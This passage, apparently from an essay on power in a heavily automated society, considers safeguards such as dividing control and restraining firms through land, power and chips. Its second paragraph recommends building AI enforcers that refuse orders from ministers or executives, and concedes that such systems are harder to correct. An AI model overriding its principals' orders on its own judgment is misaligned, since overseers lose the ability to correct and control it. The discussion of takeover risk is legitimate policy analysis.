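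### Controls that don't depend on being needed

If firms and states no longer needed people, strikes, boycotts and refusals to pay taxes would achieve very little. People could still have votes, shares and legal rights, but these would matter only if whoever enforced the law upheld them, and in a heavily automated state the enforcers would mostly be AI systems.

One safeguard would therefore be to build those systems to follow the law even when a minister or chief executive tells them not to. A police robot that refused to break up a lawful protest would restore some of the protection that people get today from officers who refuse orders. Independent testers would have to check that it would refuse. A serious drawback is that an AI system that can refuse its owner's orders is also harder to correct if it has misunderstood the law. Governments might accept such systems while voters can still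 insist on them, but a government that already had obedient ones would have little reason to replace them.

Control could also stay divided among several groups even if none of them needed ordinary people. If one group ran the power grid, another made the chips and a third commanded the army, each could stop the others from taking over. Rival countries could likewise keep a treaty because they would still fear one another's weapons. But neither arrangement would protect everyone else unless at least one of the parties wanted it to, or unless ordinary people had written protections into the terms while they still had something to bargain with.

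People could restrain automated firms by controlling land, power and chips as long as the firms had to get them from someone else. Abbott's order had force because most data centres wanted to use the public grid. A data centre with its own power station may already be outside that order, although it still needs an air pollution permit and people to repair the turbines.
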